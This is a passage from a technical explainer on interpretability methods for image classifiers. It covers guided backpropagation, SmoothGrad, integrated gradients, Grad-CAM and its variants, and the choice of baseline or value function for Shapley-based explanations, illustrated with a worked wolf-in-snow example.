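The change concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a step in most convolutional networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU passes the signal down if the number that entered it was positive. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) passes the signal down if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, combines the two conditions, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. If $x$ is the number that entered the ReLU and $R$ is the signal from the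 layer above, the ReLU passes down

$$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table shows four invented cases.

| Number entering the ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
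| −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces very sharp maps that often show fur, eyes and outlines, but these maps are not gradients of the score. They can even differ between two networks that always give the same output. Suppose one network computes the term $0.3S$ of the three-region formula with a single unit of weight 0.3, and another computes it with two units of weights 0.5 and −0.2. The gradient of this term is 0.3 in both networks. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal, so it gives 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

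Guided backpropagation's maps also depend surprisingly little on the label. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in the same photo, and guided backpropagation distinguished the objects least well of the methods they tried. They also saw it fail on photos with plain backgrounds.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues offered a different explanation for the dots. They gradually changed one photo's pixel values in a random direction, by too little for a person to notice. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply. If the gradient fluctuates this much between pictures that look identical, its value for any one picture means little, and an average over several slightly different versions should be more informative.

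SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the photo $n$ times and averages the resulting gradient maps $M_c$:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" proposes averaging a network's gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. It recommends a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with other gradient methods, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps smoother.

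The evidence for SmoothGrad is the visual judgement of Smilkov and colleagues, who inspected 200 random photos and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. They counted a map as coherent if its highlights lay on the object. But if a network relies on the background, an accurate map should highlight the background and so fail this test. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the dots SmoothGrad smooths away may accurately show how the network works, in which case removing them makes the explanation worse.

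*AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies a flaw in the sampling. Noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example beyond pure white, and the gradients there add more noise to the map. The paper measures this effect by the probability of leaving the valid range, which it reports to be as high as 12.6%. It adapts the sampling to address the problem.

For the three-region photo, SmoothGrad gives the same result as the plain gradient. The head's gradient is $0.1 + 0.4S$, and symmetric noise around $S = 1$ leaves its average at 0.5. SmoothGrad reduces local fluctuation, but it describes the neighbourhood of the full photo, so completeness still fails.

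### Saturation and integrated gradients

A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would show $x$ as irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. This problem, called saturation, also affects probabilities. If the probability of "wolf" is 0.999, its gradient with respect to the wolf logit is only about 0.001, however strong the evidence in the photo.

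DeepLIFT, one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee compared with SHAP, deals with saturation by using differences instead of gradients. It compares each unit's activity for the photo with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back through the layers. According to the DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), this produces a signal even where the gradient is zero and still takes only one backward pass.

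Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's result depends on how the network does its calculation. Consider two networks:

$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of zero, the output is 1. DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs of the first network, but 2 and −1 to those of the second. The attributions differ because DeepLIFT passes differences from layer to layer, and these do not generally obey the chain rule. With gradients, the chain rule makes the intermediate steps cancel out.

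Integrated gradients keeps true gradients but collects them along a path. The path starts at a baseline $x'$, for which the researchers use a black image, and fades in a straight line to the photo $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered from baseline to photo. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output.

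For the three-region photo, the path starts at the fully hidden photo and fades in all regions together, so that $H = B = S = \alpha$:

$$\text{IG}_H = \int_0^1 (0.1 + 0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.3, \qquad \text{IG}_B = 0, \qquad \text{IG}_S = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

These add up to 0.8, as completeness requires, and match the Shapley values. The path average splits the interaction equally between the head and the snow.

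Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points. With 20 points, the sum gives 0.31 for the head and 0.51 for the snow. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in the score and to add points if the two don't match.

### What the axioms settle

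"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues from axioms because it treats experiments as unreliable tests of an explanation. If deleting the highest-rated pixels lowers the network's score, the explanation may be right, or the network may be reacting to a strange picture. If the explanation highlights a leaf instead of the butterfly on it, either the network or the explanation may be at fault.

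Sensitivity and implementation invariance are two basic axioms for attribution methods. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom because the network's output can saturate, and deconvnets and guided backpropagation violate it too. Implementation invariance requires the same attributions for any two networks that always give the same output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance.

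Many methods meet both requirements, so Sundararajan and his co-authors added three more: completeness, linearity (which extends Shapley's additivity axiom to weighted sums), and a score of zero for any feature that has no effect. A 2004 theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path methods always satisfy these three together with implementation invariance. A path method integrates gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. One such route reveals the regions of the three-region photo one at a time in a fixed order. To exclude lopsided routes like this, the researchers added a symmetry requirement, as in Shapley's theorem. They proved that the straight line is the only single path that always meets it.

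Integrated gradients follows a single path from the baseline to the input, but an average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. The Shapley value is such an average, with one path for each order of the features. The two methods can disagree sharply. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller number along the whole path. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. The axioms therefore exclude some clear faults but don't determine one correct explanation, and they leave the choice of baseline to the user.

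The paper also applies the method to a network that grades eye disease from photos of the retina. The attributions fell on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside. An example from chemistry is more convincing, because the attributions led the researchers to a fault they could confirm independently. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers investigated and found that the network's design failed to combine the information about atoms and bonds properly.

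### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) takes gradients with respect to the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer because it captures the most meaningful patterns and still has some information about position.

An earlier method, CAM, also weighted feature maps, but it worked only if the network averaged each map and computed the label scores directly from those averages. Other networks needed rebuilding and retraining. Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, so it works with convolutional networks as they are:

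1. **Choose a score.** Take the logit $y^c$ of the label to explain.
2. **Compute gradients.** Run the backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer. This gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to each cell of each feature map $A^k$.
3. **Average.** For each feature map, average the gradients over its $Z$ cells to get one weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
4. **Combine.** Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
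5. **Keep the positive part.** Set negative cells to zero, since they are likely to belong to other labels.
6. **Enlarge.** Stretch the small grid to the size of the photo and draw it as a heat map.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to the animal's head, mostly in the top left of the photo, and the second to snow along the bottom. The gradients of the wolf logit are $G^1$ and $G^2$:

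$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averages give the head map a weight of 0.2 and the snow map a weight of 0.4. For "husky", suppose the weights are 0.3 and −0.2. The two heat maps are then

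$$L^{\text{wolf}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^{\text{husky}} = \text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ -0.4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM uses the same feature maps for both labels but weights them differently, so each label gets its own map. The wolf map is strongest on the snow, and the husky map shows only the animal.

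The explanation maps are coarse because the network's feature maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the network used in most of these experiments, has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input image. Enlarging the grid produces smooth blobs whose soft edges contain no extra information.

Grad-CAM can also be computed for the three-region photo if each region has a feature map that is 1 in that region's cell and 0 elsewhere, and $f$ takes the sums of those maps as its three inputs. The weights and the heat map values are then both 0.5, 0 and 0.7. So Grad-CAM lacks completeness, like the plain gradient, and saturation can affect it too because it uses gradients only at the photo itself.

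Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For a photo of a cat and a dog with the label "tiger cat", Grad-CAM picks out the cat, and guided backpropagation adds its stripes and pointed ears. The product is specific to the label because Grad-CAM removes the dog. Its fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so it has the same weaknesses.

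### Finding objects and telling labels apart

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeded 15% of its maximum. An answer counts as correct only if both the label and the box are right. The table's last column, computed from the others, gives the share of correctly labelled photos that also got a correct box. c-MWP is an earlier method that passes probabilities back through the network.

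| Method | Localisation error, best label | Localisation error, five labels | Labelling error, best label | Correct box, if label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient with segmentation | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% | 56% |
| c-MWP | 70.9% | 63.0% | 30.4% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% | 62% |
| CAM, on a modified network | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 64% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the plain gradient. With one label per image, it also slightly beat CAM, because the unmodified network labelled images more accurately. When the label was correct, CAM's boxes were correct slightly more often. Grad-CAM's main benefit is that it does about as well as CAM without altering the network. Another test measured whether the map's highest point lay on the named object, and also gave credit when a weak map correctly showed that an object was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%.

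A map can locate the object without showing what the network used, so the researchers tested the maps for faithfulness. They covered patches of 2,510 photos, ranked the patches by how much the score changed, and compared that ranking with each map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but a perfect match would be 1, so all the maps agreed only weakly with the effect of covering patches.

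In the first of two studies with people, 43 online workers saw maps for photos that contained two kinds of object and chose which of the two each map showed. The study used 90 combinations of photo and label, and nine people judged each map. They were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.3% with the deconvnet and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM gave people some useful information about the label and guided backpropagation gave none.

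The second study, on trust, compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using photos that both had labelled correctly. Fifty-four workers saw one map from each network and rated which seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could therefore pick the better network from the maps alone, but they did nearly as well with the older method. They may also have been rewarding tidier maps, which a better network doesn't always produce. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, so they provide weaker evidence about the plain heat map that most people now mean by Grad-CAM.

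Grad-CAM helped researchers find a bias similar to the wolf classifier's reliance on snow. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 photos of each from an image search. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, suggesting that the network relied on gender. In the training photos, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of photos the same. Retraining raised accuracy on a more balanced test set from 82% to 90%, which confirmed the bias.

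Another demonstration is harder to interpret. The researchers altered a photo of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM's maps for the dog and cat labels still highlighted both animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but the network gave those labels almost no probability. So a Grad-CAM map can show where the evidence for a label is even when that evidence had no visible effect on the prediction.

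### Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and later versions

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when a photo contains several of the same kind. In their example, an object appears in three views, and each view activates a different feature map of 80 cells. The active areas cover 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 in active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the two smaller objects almost vanish from the heat map.

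Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

The coefficients $\alpha_{ij}^{kc}$ are computed from second and third derivatives. If $Y^c$ is the exponential of the logit and the network uses ReLUs, these derivatives reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient, so one backward pass is still enough. In the example, each coefficient is one divided by the number of active cells, and all three maps get a weight of 1.

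To test faithfulness, the researchers multiplied each photo by its map, which darkens the parts with low values, and ran VGG-16 on the result. The network's confidence fell by an average of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and by 19.5% and 28.5% on a second collection, PASCAL VOC. However, maps that cover more of the photo do better on this test, since a map that kept everything visible would cause no drop. On PASCAL VOC, confidence also rose for more photos with Grad-CAM (21.4%) than with Grad-CAM++ (19.0%).

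Thirteen people with no knowledge of the field then compared maps for 250 photos and were asked which best described the object. Grad-CAM++ received 110 points out of 250, Grad-CAM received 56, and the rest went to "same". The researchers describe this as a measure of trust, but given the question, it is better evidence that Grad-CAM++ covers objects more fully.

Score-CAM does not use gradients. As Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the photo, runs the network and takes the resulting score as that map's weight. This avoids saturated and noisy gradients but, like other perturbation methods, requires many runs of the network. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so one explanation takes about 512 runs. Ablation-CAM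 is similar, but it removes each feature map inside the network and measures the change in the score.

Other versions keep the gradients but use them differently. LayerCAM multiplies each cell by its own positive gradient instead of the average for the whole map. In the tiny network, this gives the head in the top-left cell $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ and the patch of snow in the bottom-left cell $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, reversing Grad-CAM's ranking. Because it keeps this local detail, LayerCAM also works with earlier layers, which have finer grids. Integrated Grad-CAM averages along a path, as integrated gradients does, to reduce the effect of saturation.

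Finer-CAM changes the score to be explained to the difference between the logits of two similar labels, which suits a user who wants to know why the network chose "wolf" over "husky". In the tiny network, the weights become $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$ for the head map and $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ for the snow map. The heat map shows only the snow, because the head counts slightly more towards "husky". Eshghi and colleagues report that this change improved localisation on photos of similar bird species and car models, provided that the second label was a close competitor.

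They also conclude that no weighting rule is at once faithful, detailed, computationally light and usable on every model. Researchers measure success in so many ways that most published figures can't be combined into one ranking.

### Vision transformers

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients work on vision transformers without change, because these networks are also differentiable. Guided backpropagation has no direct equivalent, because most vision transformers use a smoother function instead of the ReLU.

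Grad-CAM needs a grid of features. A transformer represents each patch of the photo as a token, which is a list of numbers. A user can arrange the tokens in the same grid as the patches and treat the values of each entry across the grid as a feature map. In many vision transformers, the label scores are computed only from an additional class token, which gathers information from the patches. After the last layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the scores, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The user therefore has to take the gradients at an earlier point.

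A token's position is a less reliable guide to where its information came from than a cell's position in a convolutional feature map. Because of attention, the token for a patch of sky may contain information about an animal elsewhere in the image.

Eshghi and colleagues warn against reading attention weights as a ready-made explanation. The weights show how tokens exchange information, but a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final label. The common technique of attention rollout combines the weights from all layers but ignores the non-linear steps between them.

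The review describes an alternative by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. Their method starts with the score of one label and passes relevance back through the attention layers and skip connections, using rules meant to keep the total relevance constant. The relevance reaching each patch forms a map for that label. In their tests, the method did better than methods that use attention alone, and they later extended it to models that combine images with text. However, it requires someone to write rules for every type of component in the network, while Grad-CAM needs only a standard backward pass.

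Newer methods in the review adapt the model or the score. Prompt-CAM trains a small set of additional inputs for each label, whose attention shows the features that distinguish, for example, two species of bird. gScoreCAM explains CLIP, a model that scores how well a photo matches a text. It uses gradients to pick the most important feature maps, then weights only those by masking the photo, as Score-CAM does. This makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP. Because the user supplies the text, the map can also change with the wording.

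## What should replace a removed part of the input

LIME, SHAP and Anchors hide parts of a photo, and integrated gradients measures change from a baseline. All four therefore compare the photo with something else, which the user must choose. A plain gradient doesn't require this choice because it describes only small changes to the photo itself. Multiplying the gradient by the input reintroduces a baseline, since a pixel value of 0 then counts as absent.

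### Three choices behind an explanation

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) studied 26 methods that explain a model by removing features. They found that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which output it explains, and how it summarises the effects. The choices are independent, so the researchers could combine them in new ways to build more than 60 new methods. They trace the idea of explaining by removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing cases that differ in one circumstance.

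The original LIME for images covers the hidden parts with grey, explains the score for one label and summarises the effects with a linear model. The older occlusion method sets one part of the photo to zero at a time and records how far the score falls. Other methods explain the model's error instead of its score, which requires knowing the correct label. If the animal in the snow is a husky, for example, snow that raises the "wolf" score also raises the error. Anchors is not among the 26 methods, but the same choices describe it. It covers the hidden parts with another picture, checks only whether the label stays the same, and reports a small set of regions.

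The first row of the table gives the SHAP explanation of the photo, whose three regions are the head (H), body (B) and snow (S). Each later row changes only one of the three choices.

| Explanation | H | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fill, "wolf" score, Shapley values | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fill that looks like snow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of 1 for the label "wolf" and 0 for any other | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
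| Hiding one region at a time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

Two people can therefore both remove the snow from the same photo and measure the effect on the same classifier, yet report different values, anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

### A fill that puts the snow back

The second row uses the off-white fill that the classifier takes for snow. With $S$ fixed at 1, the score becomes

$$0.1 + 0.1H + 0.3 + 0.4H = 0.4 + 0.5H$$

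The interaction between head and snow has disappeared, because the snow is always there. The new fill changes the result of every method that compares the photo with something else.

| Method | Grey | Looks like snow |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | H 0.3, B 0, S 0.5 | H 0.5, B 0, S 0 |
| SHAP | H 0.3, B 0, S 0.5 | H 0.5, B 0, S 0 |
| Integrated gradients | H 0.3, B 0, S 0.5 | H 0.5, B 0, S 0 |
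| Anchors | head and snow | head |

Both columns are correct. The grey fill measures what separates the photo from a blank picture. The other fill measures what separates it from a snowy scene without an animal, which some users may want. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests a similar choice for loan decisions. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But a user who makes this choice by accident, not realising that the fill looks like snow, will conclude that the classifier ignores snow and miss its main fault.

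A user who can't choose one fill can average over several. If the fill looks like snow in half of the copies and is grey in the other half, the Shapley values are 0.4 for the head, 0 for the body and 0.25 for the snow, halfway between the two explanations above. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, in general, averaging the model's output over a set of baselines gives the same Shapley values as explaining the prediction against each baseline separately and averaging the explanations.

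### Conditional and interventional value functions

With tables of data, the usual practice is to fill missing features with values from other records. Researchers disagree about which records to use. Let $x_T$ be the known features of the input and $X$ a random record, with $X_{\bar{T}}$ its values for the remaining features. The two main options are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})\bigr]$$

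The conditional value function averages only over records that match the known features, while the interventional one takes the missing values from any record. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are equal only when the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the conditional and interventional functions produce different Shapley values. Two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, with both values equally common, and the model returns $x_1$. The average output is 1/2, and the output to be explained is the one for $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Under the conditional function, learning that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$ too, so the expected output rises to 1. The feature $x_2$ therefore gets 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which gives it a Shapley value of 1/4 although the model never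 uses it. Under the interventional function, setting $x_2$ to 1 doesn't change the expected output, so its Shapley value is 0.

The same data also show the weakness of the interventional function. The table includes two more models that give the same output as the first for every record that can occur.

| Model | Conditional: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Interventional: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
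| $x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| $6x_1 - 5x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 3, −2.5 |

In the last row, the interventional function runs the model on the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model returns 6 and −5. These outputs determine the explanation, even though neither pair ever occurs in the data. This is a flaw if "the model" means only the formula's behaviour on real data, but not if it means the formula itself.

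### The case for each side

Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe how the model computes its output from the numbers it receives. The real properties those numbers represent may depend on one another, but the output depends only on the numbers. Measuring one number's contribution therefore means changing it while holding the others fixed, so replacements for removed values should be drawn from their marginal distribution, without conditioning on the values that remain. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and treated this interventional version as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is correct and that attempts to improve on it made SHAP worse.

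Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view from the Shapley axioms, which guarantee that a feature with no effect on the value function gets no credit. But when the value function uses conditional expectations, a feature can affect it without affecting the model's output. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also got credit when Shapley values were computed with conditional expectations.

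Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem. When features are continuous, often no other record shares even one exact value with the input, so once one feature is known, the only matching record is the input itself. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same amount, whatever the model does. Counting near matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer an explicit baseline, which needs no estimate of how the features are distributed.

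Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, defend the conditional approach because a model learns only from realistic inputs and can behave arbitrarily on others. They tested this with 10,000 artificial records of 20 features. All the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, except in 1% of the records, where the first five pointed to the opposite value. A model trained to find these outliers identified every one, and a correct explanation had to give its five highest scores to the five odd features. Interventional explanations failed in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

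This happened because combining features from an ordinary record with features from another often produces a record with inconsistent values, so the procedure creates new outliers when explaining an existing one. This is a stronger objection than the two-feature example, because the model worked perfectly and the explanations still identified the wrong features. However, the advantage depended on knowing the distribution. Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could draw matching values exactly, which nobody can do for photos.

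In another experiment, they trained a model to use ten yes-or-no answers about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These gains agreed with the first model's conditional values. For an accurate model, conditional values therefore show how informative a feature is about the outcome, whether or not the model uses that feature.

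In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Their first case is a bank customer who wants to know how to get a loan. They trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the highest-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction.

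In the second case, a biologist uses the model only as a tool to find genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model kept only some of the genes from each group of similar ones. The conditional ranking, which spreads credit over the whole group, recovered more of the 40. Biologists can also change the model. When Chen and colleagues switched to a type that itself spreads weight over similar genes, interventional values could reflect the groups too.

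The loan result was almost certain in advance. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to the average. Janzing and colleagues also tested the two functions on linear models and used the same product as the correct answer. These tests confirm what interventional values mean, but they provide little independent evidence that people should want them. The better argument is that the interventional function describes the model rather than the data. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on snow is asking about the classifier, and Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional function for most uses of this kind.

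*Explaining by Removing*, by Covert and colleagues, gives the most general argument for using conditional expectations. It shows that no other approach makes the predictions for different sets of features consistent with the rules of probability. This consistency matters when a prediction from partial information is supposed to be the best one possible with that information, but less when the user wants to know how a fixed program responds to a change.

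A third value function accounts for causes outside the model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version that splits a feature's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that works through other features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the calculation by skipping combinations of features that must give the same result as another, for example because one feature blocks all the influence of another. Both methods require a diagram of which features cause which. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ would get 1/4 if it caused $x_1$, and 0 if both had a common cause. Patches of a photo usually have a common cause, the scene that produced them, so for photos the causal version mostly reduces to the interventional one.

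### Both value functions on the three-region photo

Suppose that half of a photo collection shows wolves in snow, like the three-region photo, and the other half shows empty meadows, which the classifier treats like grey. The average "wolf" score is 0.5. A conditional fill completes each copy to match what is visible. Any one of the three regions is enough to establish that the rest must be a wolf in snow, so the score rises to 0.9 as soon as the first region appears. Each region comes first in a third of the orders, so it gets a third of the rise.

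| Value function | H | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Interventional | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |

The wolf's body gets as much credit as the snow, although the classifier ignores the body. A perfect generator of realistic photos would therefore hide the classifier's reliance on snow in the same collection that caused it. The interventional fill reveals this reliance, but only by showing the classifier snow with no wolf and a wolf's head on a meadow, combinations that never occur in the collection.

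This collection is extreme. If some wolves stood on grass, a conditional fill would sometimes put grass around the head, and the snow would again get more credit than the body.

### Grey, blur and other photos

The simplest replacements are a fixed colour and zero, which often means black. They take little compute and give the same result every time. However, they create sharp-edged shapes that a classifier may never have seen in training, and the filled region still carries information if the network has learned to recognise something of that colour.

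LIME's software avoids the sharp contrast by filling each removed patch with its average colour. Meaningful Perturbations, which looks for a small area whose removal lowers the score, blurs that area for a similar reason. Covert and colleagues object that blurring doesn't fully remove anything, because the blurred area still depends on what was there. Blurring removes fine texture well but leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable. Filling a patch with its average colour can also leave its content recognisable, as Sokol and Flach pointed out for snow.

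Filling the gaps with parts of other photos gives the classifier natural colours and textures and comes closest to the interventional function. Anchors does this when it overlays another image. The combined images are usually still unrealistic, and the fill can introduce new evidence, such as a second animal. Averaging over many photos reduces the influence of any one of them but requires more runs. Explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated.

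Tests that delete the highest-rated pixels need a fill as well, so they can favour explanations made with the same one.

### Generated fills

Image generators can approximate the conditional function. David, Keane and Noh (2019) used them in *GANchors* to improve Anchors. They object to Anchors' overlays because a precise rule may only reflect how the classifier reacts to strange combinations. They replace the overlays with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network is trained to turn random numbers into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

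To fill the gaps around an anchor, the method starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the image generated from them closely matches the visible patches. It then keeps the original patches and takes the rest from the generated image. Different starting numbers lead to different completions. Adjusting the numbers is slow, so David and colleagues also trained a network, the "diverse encoder", to suggest eight good starting points for each masked image.

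They compared the fills on handwritten digits, each divided into 15 segments, with one test image per digit and three trials for each image.

| Fill | Average time | Precision | Segments in the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of other images | 0.08 minutes | 0.982 | 4.2 |
| GAN, random starting points | 4.46 minutes | 0.987 | 1.87 |
| GAN, diverse encoder | 1.62 minutes | 0.993 | 1.63 |

The anchors shrank by more than half, but this doesn't show that they describe the classifier better. If the visible curve occurs only in a 2, the generator produces only 2s, and the classifier is never tested on a copy it might classify differently. David and colleagues acknowledge that a segment in such an anchor may only be correlated with the segments that led to the prediction. The precision figures are also hard to compare, because each was measured on copies made with a different fill.

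They also explained a classifier that detects smiles. The anchors consisted of the mouth, the lower face or both, and tended to be smaller than those from the original method. These anchors are plausible, but a generator given a smiling mouth will add smiling eyes, so they can't show whether the classifier also uses the eyes.

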